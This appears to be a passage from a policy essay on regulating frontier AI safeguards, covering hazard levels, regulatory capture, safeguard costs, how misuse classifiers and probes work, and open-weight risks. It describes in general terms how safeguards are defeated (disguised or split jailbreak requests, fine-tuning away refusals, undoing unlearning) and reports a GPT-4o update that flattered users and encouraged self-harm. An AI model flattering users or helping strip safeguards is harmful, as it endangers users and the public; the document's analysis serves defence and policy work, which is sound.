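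*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned American proposal from November, would have the government set hazard levels instead. The standards agency NIST, the national laboratories, and defence, intelligence and health agencies would define the levels and the safeguards each one requires. The levels would be modelled on the Department of Energy's nuclear hazard categories and the biosafety levels that American health authorities set for laboratories. They would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Federal examiners working inside the companies would check that each model's safeguards match its level.

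This best fits "same capability, same safeguards", because every developer would face the same levels and none would grade itself. It would also give B a fixed requirement to plan for, which A could not change by announcing something new. But the comparison with biosafety levels is a little too favorable, because a pathogen's dangers change slowly, while a new tool can raise an AI model's ability within weeks.

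The proposal doesn't explain how the agencies would decide which safeguards each level needs. They could start with the safeguards several developers already use on models at that level, then adjust for the risk that remains. The proposal allows six months to publish the levels, about as long as a follower takes to catch up. In the meantime, a regulator could use a compute threshold to decide which developers must test their models, and base the required safeguards on the test results.

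## Cost, firm size and the objection that strict rules protect the largest firms

"Same capability, same safeguards" would hold a company with 100 staff to the same standard as Google if their models were equally dangerous. Critics object that such strict rules protect the largest firms, because the leaders have already paid for their safeguards and smaller rivals have not. The cost is a serious problem for a small developer with a capable model, but it is a poor excuse for Google, Meta or xAI, which can afford whatever the leaders can. Helping the small developer with the cost is probably better than letting it protect its model less.

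### How a strict rule can benefit the leader

Many safeguards cost about the same whether a developer has a thousand customers or 100 million. The developer has to design a misuse classifier, restrict access to the weights and hire testers before its first sale. The leading developer has already done this. If a regulator makes the leader's level of safeguards compulsory, the leader pays nothing new, a lagging developer has to pay to catch up, and a firm considering entering the market may decide not to.

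Salop and Scheffman set out the general theory in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983). A firm can profit from a change that raises its own costs if the change raises the market price by more. Suppose A and B both sell subscriptions at $20 a month. A new rule adds $1 to A's cost per subscription and $5 to B's, and B's price rise lets A charge $22. A now earns $1 more on every subscription it keeps. If A already had the safeguard, its costs don't rise and it earns $2 more. Unlike in a price war, A doesn't have to lose money first or drive B out of business.

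The strategy works only if prices rise. Customers who can switch to a cheap open-weight model outside the rule will limit what A can charge, so A has a reason to want the rule to cover those models too.

Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explains why such rules can win political support. Baptists wanted laws against Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers welcomed the same laws because they closed legal competitors for a day. Politicians could please both groups while citing only the Baptists' reasons. The story is a good reason to check who gains from a rule, but it doesn't show that the rule is bad, since Sunday drinking may have been harmful regardless of what bootleggers earned from the ban.

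### What happened after Europe's data protection law

The best-known evidence from another field comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in May 2018. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked more than 27,000 websites and the outside companies that supplied them with advertising, analytics and similar tools. In the week after the law took effect, websites cut their use of these suppliers by 15% for EU visitors. They were more likely to drop small suppliers, so concentration in the supplier market rose by 17%, and Google and Facebook gained share.

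Most of this change had disappeared by the end of 2018, although it lasted in advertising, the category that regulators watched most closely. A second study, *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022), found a larger effect, estimating that the law led about a third of the apps on Google's store to leave and halved the number of new ones.

These results make the objection credible, but GDPR applies to firms of almost any size, while California's SB 53 puts its main duties only on large developers. Websites also chose which suppliers to keep, and some may have picked Google because a large company seemed legally safer. Customers of AI developers might favor large developers for the same reason if a safeguard rule were vague. They would have less reason to if a small developer could show that it had passed a public test.

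### Who makes the objection about AI

Investors have argued for years that strict rules protect the largest firms. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen used the economist Bruce Yandle's term "bootleggers" for AI chief executives who would profit from regulation that kept out startups and open-source competitors.

The most prominent critic now is David Sacks, another venture capitalist, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers. When Dario Amodei called for federal legislation in November 2026, Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry's big companies end up controlling the rules meant to restrain them. He argued that "These are fixed costs that big labs can absorb" (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). He added that the plan could not work for the many small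 custom models that businesses use. VandeHei and Allen reply that safety advocates have long worried about small models too, especially those that users can download and strip of their guardrails.

Sacks's argument is partly about which companies the rules should cover. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, he objected that a proposed threshold of 10^25 training operations is about one-hundredth of what the leading models use. In October, he had conceded that some ideas in a bill he attributed to Anthropic "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", but warned that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026)). Someone who holds this view could accept a strict benchmark for Google and xAI.

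Supporters of open models have a related complaint. ChinaTechNews.com's *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026) reports Sacks's charge that Anthropic wanted to discourage American companies from building on Chinese open models. The dispute was about alleged theft of intellectual property rather than safeguards, but Sacks's examples show how a firm can get a capable model without paying to train one from scratch. The startup Thinking Machines and the coding company Cursor both further trained the open-weight Kimi K2.5.

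Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, explains that Sacks prefers product liability to an approval system. Liability would spare small firms the upfront cost of approval. Hovenkamp (2026), in *Antitrust and AI’s Threat to Humanity*, doubts that enforcement after the fact is generally enough, because if it were, so many bodies probably wouldn't set standards in advance for things like building materials and electrical goods. Liability is also weakest against small firms, which the objection is meant to protect. A company with $20 million in assets can't pay for a $1 billion disaster, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to prevent one.

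### The three-company standards body

Suspicion of the leaders grew in September 2026, when OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) traces the idea to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who wanted an organisation to test the most powerful models before release. It would be patterned on FINRA, the private body that regulates American stockbrokers. Hassabis expected the industry to provide most of the money, because large-scale testing needs expensive computing power and highly paid staff.

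The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* later reported that the three companies were going ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by early 2027. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that it is tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would set standards for testing models, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors, though nobody has said how it would enforce them. The companies had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration.

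This arrangement differs greatly from the FINRA model because it has no equivalent of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises FINRA and has to approve most of its rules. That oversight makes it harder for large brokers to write rules against small ones.

The angriest response came from Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of Cohere, a smaller Canadian developer. In Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, Gomez accepts that AI needs guardrails but calls the big companies' plans "a cartel by any other name". He compares them to the SEC's system for recognising credit rating agencies. In 1975 the SEC recognised three agencies but never published criteria for how others could qualify, and 25 years later there were still only three. The agencies took payment from the companies whose bonds they graded, and later gave top ratings to securities backed by bad mortgages.

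The comparison works well for a body that would certify auditors, but the rating agencies did their worst damage by being too lenient. The three AI companies could also be too lenient. If all three have to agree on a standard, Google, whose flagship did much worse than the other two companies' in FAR.AI's test, may hold out for one it can already meet. A lagging developer might then face expensive paperwork but weak safeguard requirements, which would harm both competition and safety.

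Gomez also has an interest in where the benchmark is set. Cohere came last of twelve companies in SaferAI's study of safety frameworks and would have to improve a lot to meet almost any strict benchmark.

Other critics object more to the leading developers' role than to the cost. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should police itself at all, and notes that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the large developers' request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, supports independent standard-setting and auditing over a regulator that the White House controls. Independence from the leading developers seems just as important as independence from the White House. At a minimum, the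 standard-setting body should publish its criteria, let smaller developers vote, and have someone who doesn't sell a model choose the benchmark.

### Replies to the objection

The most effective reply is that several of the lagging developers are rich. In FAR.AI's test, the two models that attackers could break cheaply came from Google and xAI. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had revenue of $350 billion in 2024, and xAI is run by Elon Musk, the world's richest man. Meta and Alibaba, which trailed the leaders in the Future of Life Institute's index, are also very large companies. Anthropic and OpenAI are much younger than Google, so a rule that made Google match their safeguards would hardly protect incumbents.

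A second reply is that strict safety rules and competition often coexist. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks accuses Anthropic's Dario Amodei of trying to create a "DMV for AI"*, argues that licensing doesn't necessarily lead to regulatory capture, and that many industries thrive under safety regulation. This answers only the claim that capture is inevitable. Capture has occurred in some industries, such as credit rating.

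Anthropic's proposals are mixed evidence about its motives. Amodei says Anthropic publishes safety methods partly so that competitors can adopt them, which lowers competitors' costs. CSIS also found that an earlier Anthropic proposal for a transparency law was the only one of nine frameworks without security measures such as protecting model weights. A company trying to burden its rivals would probably have included such measures, since it had already paid for its own. But Amodei now wants embedded evaluators and regular audits, and a large company can spread their cost over far more sales than a small one.

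### What the safeguards cost

Developers publish few figures on the cost of safeguards, and those figures cover computing better than staff. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, reported that an early version of Anthropic's classifiers added 23.7% to the computing needed to run a model. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* (2026) reported an addition of about 1% for a later design, in which a first check that uses little computing sends only suspicious exchanges to a second that needs more. OpenAI's new monitoring, by contrast, adds about 20%. A regulator should therefore not assume that a safeguard will keep costing what it cost the first firm to deploy it.

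Developers lose sales when their safeguards refuse legitimate requests. Sharma and colleagues found that the early classifiers refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic, a difference too small to be statistically significant. But that figure is an average, and a company that sells mainly to biologists could lose far more, because some models often refuse legitimate biology questions.

Automated testing is cheap. FAR.AI's automated testing of Grok 4.5 cost a few thousand dollars. Expert testers and auditors cost much more.

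Staff are probably the largest fixed cost. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics put median pay for information security analysts at $124,910 in 2024, and frontier developers compete for people who earn several times as much. Building a classifier also takes researchers who could otherwise improve the product, and safety budgets never include that lost work.

### Two firms compared

Suppose one developer has yearly revenue of $50 million, another has $5 billion, and both sell a model that needs strong safeguards. Each employee costs $400,000 a year, including benefits and equipment. Each firm spends 40% of its revenue on running its models, the classifier raises that expense by 1%, and false refusals lose each firm about 0.4% of its sales. The larger firm needs more security staff because it has more buildings, servers and employees to protect.

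| Yearly cost | Firm with $50 million | Firm with $5 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier staff | $4 million (10 people) | $12 million (30 people) |
| Security staff | $6 million (15 people) | $60 million (150 people) |
| Testing and audits | $1 million | $5 million |
| Extra computing | $0.2 million | $20 million |
| Sales lost to false refusals | $0.2 million | $20 million |
| **Total** | **$11.4 million (23% of revenue)** | **$117 million (2.3% of revenue)** |

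The small firm pays ten times as large a share of its revenue. If the classifier added 20% to computing costs instead of 1%, the small firm would pay 30% and the large one 10%, only three times the share. Cheaper classifiers therefore lower costs for both firms but make the burden more unequal, because most of the remaining cost is salaries. The staff numbers are guesses, and the result depends heavily on them. If the small firm needed 30 security staff instead of 15, its total would rise to 35% of revenue.

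For many firms, however, revenue is the wrong comparison. Training GPT-4 probably cost more than the small firm earns in a year. A company that trains models on that scale is usually funded by investors, and if it spends $500 million a year, $11.4 million is again only 2.3%. The burden is much heavier for a firm that has little money and obtained a capable model cheaply, for example by further training an open-weight one, yet its model could be as dangerous as anyone else's.

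This suggests setting the required level of protection separately from the cost of reaching it. American air pollution law similarly reserves its easier standard for sites with low emissions, whatever the size of the company. If a small developer can't afford to protect a model that would give real help with a biological weapon, it could sell only to a few vetted customers or choose a less capable model.

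### Thresholds for revenue and computing

The usual remedy is to exempt small firms. According to Lawfare, Amodei has cited the $500 million revenue thresholds in SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as protection for smaller developers, but startups dispute this. Anthropic's June 2026 proposal to Congress would apply to models trained with more than 10^25 operations, but only if the developer earned over $500 million from AI or spent over $1 billion on AI research and development (Quartz, 2026).

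The second condition matters a great deal for Sacks's objection. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, a training run of 10^25 operations costs about $14 million, and one of 10^27 costs about $1.4 billion. A threshold of 10^25 alone could cover a firm with $50 million in revenue, and would cover more such firms as computing got cheaper. Adding Anthropic's revenue and spending test would exempt that firm until its revenue grew at least tenfold or it raised a great deal of money.

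Both kinds of threshold are easy to avoid. A large company could stay under a revenue threshold by putting a model in a subsidiary with little revenue, or by giving the model away while it builds a market. A well-funded laboratory with nothing on sale has no revenue, so a spending test is useful. A developer could avoid a computing threshold by building on someone else's model and counting only its own additional training. Regulators can close some of these gaps by counting the whole corporate group and all the computing that went into a model, including the original developer's.

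Incumbents can also abuse thresholds by lobbying for one just low enough to catch their nearest challengers. And any sharp cutoff, such as $500 million, gives a growing firm a reason to stay just below it. It would be better to phase in reporting and audit duties as firms grow, and to base safeguards on each model's capability.

The EU is more flexible. CSIS notes that the EU's computing thresholds are lower than the American ones, and that the EU can also designate a smaller model directly if it poses systemic risk. This power would cover a small firm with a dangerous model. But competitors could lobby to have a rival's model designated, so the regulator should have to publish the test results behind each designation.

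### Longer deadlines, shared services and subsidised testing

Extra time helps a small firm that can't hire 25 specialists at once. But developers replace their models every few months, so if each new model had its own 12-month deadline, the firm might never have to comply. The 12 months should start with the developer's first model above the capability threshold and not restart with later ones. Until they end, the developer could limit the riskiest uses to vetted customers.

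Sharing services cuts the fixed costs. A cloud company could host the weights in a secure facility and run a classifier for dozens of small developers. If the small firm in the example above paid $1 million for such a service and it replaced half of the firm's classifier and security staff, the total cost would fall from $11.4 million to $7.4 million, or 15% of revenue. Openly available classifiers might reduce the cost further.

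The biggest cloud companies, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, also develop models, so they could overcharge a competitor or learn about its customers. Gomez cites the precedent of European carmakers, which won an exemption from competition law in 1985 after arguing that cars were so complex and safety-critical that manufacturers needed to control who sold and serviced them. A regulator could require providers to offer everyone the same terms and to keep customers' data away from their own model teams. Shared classifiers also have a technical drawback, because an attack that gets past one could work against every developer that rents it.

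Public money could pay for testing. CSIS reports that earlier versions of SB 53 and RAISE required outside evaluation and that legislators removed the requirement, in New York's case after fierce opposition. Free tests for small developers might soften that opposition. But the government's testing capacity currently goes to firms that need no subsidy. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that evaluates frontier models, has agreements to test models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI before release. Large firms should pay the full cost of their own tests, so that the public budget can go to smaller developers. Even then, a firm might use repeated free tests to tune its model to pass them, or advertise a pass as a government endorsement. To reduce these risks, the testers could limit attempts, change the attacks each time and publish failures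 as well as passes.

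## Whether lagging developers can obtain the leaders' methods

Lagging developers can probably obtain most of what they need to match the leaders' misuse safeguards, but they will need months and will have to do much of the work themselves. Anthropic has published the design of its classifiers in enough detail for a competent team to build something similar. Anyone can also download free classifiers, though these seem to be much weaker. Expert knowledge of the threats and experience of defending a live product are harder to obtain. It would be unfair to hold a lagging developer to the leaders' level if it had no way of getting that knowledge and experience.

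Safeguards reach other developers in several ways. A leader may publish a method that others can reproduce. A company may release working software, as Meta does with a classifier called Llama Guard, or sell a service, as HackerOne does when it recruits people to attack a client's model. Developers keep other things secret, such as their trained classifiers and their records of real attacks. One safeguard can combine all of these, so B may know how A built its classifier but not have the data that A trained it on.

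### How Constitutional Classifiers work

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are probably the best-documented example. Sharma and colleagues start with a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the classifier should block and allow. The one for chemical weapons blocks help with making, obtaining or spreading the most dangerous chemicals, but allows subjects such as common medicines, cooking and school chemistry.

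A language model without refusal training then writes requests and answers for every category on the list. Software translates and rephrases these examples and wraps some in known jailbreaks, so that a classifier trained on them learns to recognise disguised dangerous requests. The team trains two classifiers on this data. One checks the user's request. The other checks the answer as the main model writes it, and estimates after each word fragment how likely the finished answer is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system cuts the answer off.

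The best-known results come from two versions of Anthropic's classifiers. More than 180 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking a prototype, and none of them got detailed answers to all ten test questions. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for a commercial product. The improved version refused only an extra 0.38% of traffic, but it was tested with automated attacks instead. It blocked 95% of them, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers. Anthropic says that people in a bug-bounty programme eventually found one universal jailbreak.

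One comparison is discouraging for B, which relies on refusal training. On a sample of attacks from the human test, a model with no safeguards gave harmful answers about 16% of the time. Refusal training reduced that only to about 14%, while adding both classifiers reduced it to 0.5%. The testers worded many of these attacks to look innocent, which may make refusal training seem weaker than it usually is.

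### The cheaper successor

The first design judged requests and answers separately, so attackers could scatter pieces of a request through a long text, or get the model to answer in code words that looked harmless on their own. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a replacement that judges requests and answers together.

Reading everything this way cost 50% more than the old system, so they added a cheap first check. A probe, which is a simple formula applied to the main model's internal activity, screens all traffic. It costs almost nothing because the main model has already done most of the calculation. For a model with 27 billion parameters, the probe needs about 377,000 operations per word fragment, while even a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion. The probe passes roughly 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the system then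 combines their scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The new system needs only 3.5% as much computing as the old one. In a month-long trial on real traffic, it would have refused 0.05% of requests. The old system's earlier refusal rate was 0.38%, but the version Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt for comparison refused 0.073%. Much of the drop from 0.38% to 0.05% may therefore come from how they set the thresholds.

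It is less certain that the new system is harder to break. Testers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts, against 13 in 695,000 for the old system. At the old system's rate, they would have found 3.7 on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. Skilled outsiders with automated tools also found universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version.

### What others have built from the published work

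Anthropic has published the training steps and formulas for its classifiers, its rules for chemical weapons, and a list of practical tips. It has not released the trained classifiers or their training data, and Sharma and colleagues left out some details to protect the system. The prototype also used a different set of rules from the published one, covering biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as well as chemical ones.

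He, Sel and colleagues (2026) have already built on this material. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, they used the chemical rules to train probes for open-weight models from Meta, Alibaba and Google, running all their experiments on a single high-end chip. With the probes set to wrongly flag 1% of harmless exchanges, their design caught about 36% more of the harmful ones than strong earlier designs.

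This is good evidence that the recipe works on other companies' models, but weaker evidence that B could follow it alone. Several of the researchers work at Anthropic, and its fellowship programme supported others. A version of Claude without refusal training wrote the chemical training examples, and B would have to make a similar version of its own model.

Google DeepMind is a more realistic test, because it competes with Anthropic. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) builds on Anthropic's published research to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, so the researchers designed new kinds of probe. They then paired a probe with a language model that judged only the uncertain cases. The pair made fewer errors than the language model alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. Google has put probes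 based on this work into Gemini, and the paper presents the experience as a case study for other developers.

Yet six months later, Gemini 3.1 Pro did badly in FAR.AI's test. The probes may not have covered the product or the kinds of request FAR.AI tested. Kramár and colleagues had warned that their techniques did not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, but FAR.AI did not use adaptive attacks. Whatever the reason, Google, one of the world's richest companies, had read the leader's papers and used some of the ideas but was still far behind.

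### Openly released classifiers

B could avoid most of this work by downloading a finished classifier. The versions in this table appear in four papers on safety classifiers and attacks: *Opir* (2026), *DARWIN* (2026), *AprielGuard* (2025) and *Less Diverse, Less Safe* (2025).

| Classifier | Maker | Recent version | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | Meta | Llama Guard 4 | Meta's own terms |
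| ShieldGemma | Google | ShieldGemma 2, which adds image screening | Google's own terms |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | OpenAI | 20 billion and 120 billion parameters | Apache 2.0 |
| Qwen3Guard | Alibaba | Qwen3Guard-Gen, 8 billion parameters | Apache 2.0 |
| Granite Guardian | IBM | Granite Guardian 4.1, 8 billion parameters | Apache 2.0 |

The license terms would not stop a small developer from using the software. Apache 2.0 lets anyone use, change and sell it on light conditions. Google's terms forbid certain uses, and Meta's require companies to ask for permission only if they had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out.

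Performance is the bigger obstacle. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten open classifiers on 1,445 prompts. The best, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard, judged 85.3% correctly overall, but its accuracy was 91.0% on prompts from public collections and only 33.8% on 145 prompts written for the study. It may have seen the public prompts in training. The new prompts may also have been harder, since many presented a harmful request as business or academic work.

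Other classifiers failed in different ways. The Llama Guard models rarely blocked a harmless prompt, but they caught at most 22% of the harmful ones. A version of Granite Guardian lost 6.5 points on the new prompts, the smallest drop of the ten, but it sometimes answered a harmful request instead of classifying it. In *Less Diverse, Less Safe*, attack prompts written with the help of one open model got past Llama Guard 3 and 4 and two OpenAI moderation services about 82% of the time on average.

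None of these numbers is comparable with Anthropic's 95%, because the attacks were different. No public test seems to have run the open classifiers and a leader's private system against the same attacks. Young's new prompts are also weak evidence about biology, since more than half used research or business pretexts. I still would not expect a downloaded classifier to match a leader's system against biological, chemical or cyber misuse. Most open classifiers are general moderation tools, and one that misses two thirds of unfamiliar prompts is a poor defence against someone who keeps trying.

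A developer with expert rules of its own could do better with gpt-oss-safeguard, which applies whatever written policy its user supplies. It has no default policy, so *AprielGuard* tests it with one written for that purpose. Narrow coverage can also require little training data. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) describes BioSafe-Guard, a small classifier trained on 300 requests to design toxins and 300 harmless requests about proteins. The classifier cut the paper's measure of harmful output to 0.5% or less on all 32 models tested. But it reads only the request and covers only one kind of biological misuse, and 600 examples can hardly cover every way of disguising a harmful request.

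### What B still has to supply

B needs people who know which information is dangerous. He et al. found that their probes did worse on a general set of high-stakes conversations than on chemistry and biology, and they partly blame vague rules that no expert had checked. B can start from Anthropic's chemical rules, but for biology it would have to hire specialists or get help from a government laboratory or a biosecurity nonprofit.

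B also has to tune the classifier to its own customers, since Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers increased refusals more on chemistry questions than on ordinary traffic. They also found that larger classifiers were harder to fool, so a developer with only small models may get a weaker result from the same method.

Even a good classifier can fail if engineers connect it badly. During Anthropic's human test, a programming error let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer, which made it seem that one person had found a universal jailbreak. B would probably make its own mistakes, and it would need testers to find them. Anthropic paid out $95,000 in its testing programme, or about $20 per estimated hour of testing.

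After release, B needs staff to watch for attacks and repair weaknesses. If B's classifier flags 0.05% of a million daily exchanges, someone has to decide what to do about 500 flags a day, most of them probably harmless. Copying A's software would not give B these staff or their experience.

FAR.AI claims that known defences would close the gaps it found, but Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest safeguards to more than a year of repeated testing and improvement. A lagging developer can start from a leader's current design and avoid the leader's early mistakes, which should save a lot of time, but it still has to do the testing.

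### Secrets, licences and the reward for invention

A regulator can require a lagging developer to match the leader's protection without forcing the leader to hand over its methods, if it requires a result and lets the lagging developer choose how to reach it, as American water law does. The lagging developer would then need the leader's secrets only if no published or purchasable method were good enough.

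Under section 308 of the US Clean Air Act, a federal court can order a patent owner to license its technology on reasonable terms, but only if another company needs the technology to meet certain standards, has no reasonable alternative, and competition might otherwise suffer. An AI law could copy this, but it might not help B much, because A's most useful knowledge is more likely to be secret than patented. B would also want the data used to train A's probe and advice from the people who built it, since the probe itself reads the internal activity of A's model and would be no use to B.

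Forced sharing could also discourage invention. If competitors received every new safeguard immediately, A would have less reason to pay for the next one. But exclusivity doesn't seem to be the main reward at present, because Anthropic published its method voluntarily and Google built on it. A cheaper classifier also saves A money even after B copies it. Requiring B to match only available safeguards might encourage publication, since A could bind its competitors by publishing its safeguards. That power would be another reason to count only safeguards that outsiders have tested.

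The security objection to sharing methods depends on what the leading developer discloses. Anthropic described the prototype's architecture to the people attacking it, who still found no universal jailbreak, so publishing the general design seems fairly safe. Releasing a trained classifier is riskier because attackers can practise on their own copy without risking an account ban. The same is true of any open classifier that a lagging developer downloads. Detailed biology rules and examples of successful attacks could be dangerous in themselves.

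Restricted sharing is a reasonable compromise for such material. FAR.AI offers the unredacted version of its report to governments, AI safety institutes, frontier developers and established security researchers who ask for it. Developers could share rules and attack examples in the same way if competition authorities allowed it and smaller firms could take part.

### A test for "available"

Before deciding that a safeguard is available to a lagging developer, a regulator could ask who can obtain it, at what price, how soon, and what evidence shows that it works. That evidence should include a test by someone other than the inventor, preferably on a different model and against current attacks.

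| Safeguard | Who can obtain it | Price | How soon | Proof | Available to B? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe and classifier for chemical misuse | Any developer that controls its own model | Staff, plus about 1% more computing in Anthropic's case | Months to a year | Anthropic's tests and related work by others | Yes, with a deadline |
| Open classifier used as downloaded | Almost anyone | Free, apart from computing | Days | Poor results on unfamiliar attacks | Yes, but probably too weak to match A |
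| Paid attack testing | Any developer | $95,000 in Anthropic's programme | Weeks to months | It exposed faults in Anthropic's own system | Yes |
| A's private biology rules and attack records | Only A | Not for sale | Unknown | Outsiders cannot check | No |

The deadline should depend on when the lagging developer could first have started. Anthropic published its first paper in January 2025 and activated its stronger biology safeguards that May, though it had surely begun work much earlier. For a developer starting now, it seems reasonable to allow six months to deploy a first version and a year to withstand the attacks that the leaders' safeguards can withstand. Google and xAI have had the first paper for almost two years and the second for 11 months, so they would find it hard to argue that the method is unavailable.

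If a safeguard fails the test, B should still have to provide the best protection it can obtain. For a model that could give real help with a biological weapon, that protection may be enough for only a limited release to vetted customers.

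## Holding open-weight developers to closed developers' safeguards

A developer that publishes its model's weights gets little protection from the leaders' classifiers, even if it can build them, because anyone who downloads the model can run it without the classifiers. It has to rely on other measures, such as keeping dangerous material out of the training data, testing how dangerous the model becomes after tampering, and releasing the weights late or not at all. The best requirement is probably to match the most careful open-weight developers and keep the weights private if the risk exceeds a set limit.

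### What survives a download

| Closed developer's safeguard | What happens once the weights are public |
|---|---|
| Misuse classifiers | People who run the model themselves can leave them out |
| Account bans and identity checks | They work only on services that choose to apply them |
| Monitoring for misuse | The developer can't see what people do with their own copies |
| Patches and withdrawal | Existing copies stay as they are unless their owners update them |
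| Refusal training | It works until someone trains it away |
| Filtering of training data | Much of the protection remains, unless users supply the missing information |
| Weight security | It protects the model only until release |

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI restored the previous version of GPT-4o after outsiders found that an update flattered users and encouraged self-harm. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over three million downloads a month, because nobody can recall the downloaded copies.

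Classifiers and account bans are still of some use when customers reach an open model through a hosting company, which can apply both. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, also argue that the largest models take so much computing power and skill to run and modify that the risk comes mainly from well-resourced attackers. Their framework was produced jointly by Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.ai, which develops the GLM models.

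Running a large model is easier than this suggests. Amazon's Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, according to KIberblick's *Amazon Ergo* (2026). At four bits each, they take up 550 gigabytes, which fits on eight 80-gigabyte chips. If each chip rents for $2 an hour, an attacker can run the model for $16 an hour. Modifying the model takes more skill, but one capable team can do it and publish the result for others to use. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have already altered to disable their safeguards.

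### Filtering the training data

Removing dangerous material before training, so that the model never learns it, seems to be the most durable safeguard. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this with biology in *Deep Ignorance*. About 92% of the documents passed an initial keyword check. The strictest version of the filter removed the rest, while other versions had a small classifier judge them. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training. The team trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters, some on filtered data and others on unfiltered data, then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology by fine-tuning (further training on selected text).

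The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times what the best earlier defences withstood. The models got no worse at unrelated tasks.

The result is impressive by the standards of the field, but the attack was cheap. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so the attack needed about 6 × 6.9 billion parameters × 300 million tokens, or 1.2 × 10^19 operations. At the chip speed and rental price used earlier for training runs, that comes to about $17. The same attack on Mistral Large 4, a French open-weight model that uses 49 billion parameters per token, would cost about $120, plus the overhead of splitting a large model across many chips. Collecting the right text may be harder than paying for the chips, but Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how big an obstacle that is.

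The filter's worst known failure is that, even without further training, the model can use the missing information if a user supplies it in documents, for example through a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues added a second defence that scrambles the model's internal processing of harmful topics. This helped, but none of their defences withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied documents.

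*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports a less encouraging result from filtering. OpenAI had roughly halved the amount of several biology datasets in gpt-oss's training, yet gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a similar model trained without that reduction. Halving the material is much weaker than removing it, so the two results are compatible. They suggest that a regulator should ask how much data a developer removed and what knowledge remains in the model, since "we filter our data" could describe either approach.

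Casper and colleagues find that filtering works best for whole scientific fields and less well for niche topics or behaviors such as toxic language. It is not yet known whether filtering can remove offensive hacking skills without removing defensive ones, or whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need more extensive filtering.

### Training that resists tampering

Other methods try to block access to dangerous knowledge the model has already learned. Ordinary refusal training does this very poorly. Wallace and colleagues rewarded gpt-oss for answering unsafe requests and brought its refusal rate close to zero without reducing its general ability.

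"Unlearning" methods are meant to erase the knowledge itself, but often only hide it. Bengio and colleagues report that attackers can undo the unlearning by fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples. Tse and colleagues cite a case in which ten examples on unrelated subjects were enough.

The researchers who design these defences often report that they withstand thousands of training steps. When other researchers attack the same defences, the best survive only several hundred, according to Casper and colleagues, and the more durable ones tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. The studies are also hard to compare because they use different attacks and measures. *TamperBench* (2026) tries to fix this by applying a common set of tests to 21 open-weight models under nine kinds of tampering. A regulator should give little credit for tamper resistance that only the developer has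 tested.

A newer idea is to confine dangerous abilities to separate parts of the model during training and leave those parts out of the release. Researchers have shown this only at small scale.

### Attacking the model before release

A developer can't prevent tampering, but it can find out what a tampered model could do. OpenAI did this before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues simulated an attacker who had expert staff, strong training software and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They trained one version to answer dangerous biology questions using a web browser, and another to solve hacking puzzles.

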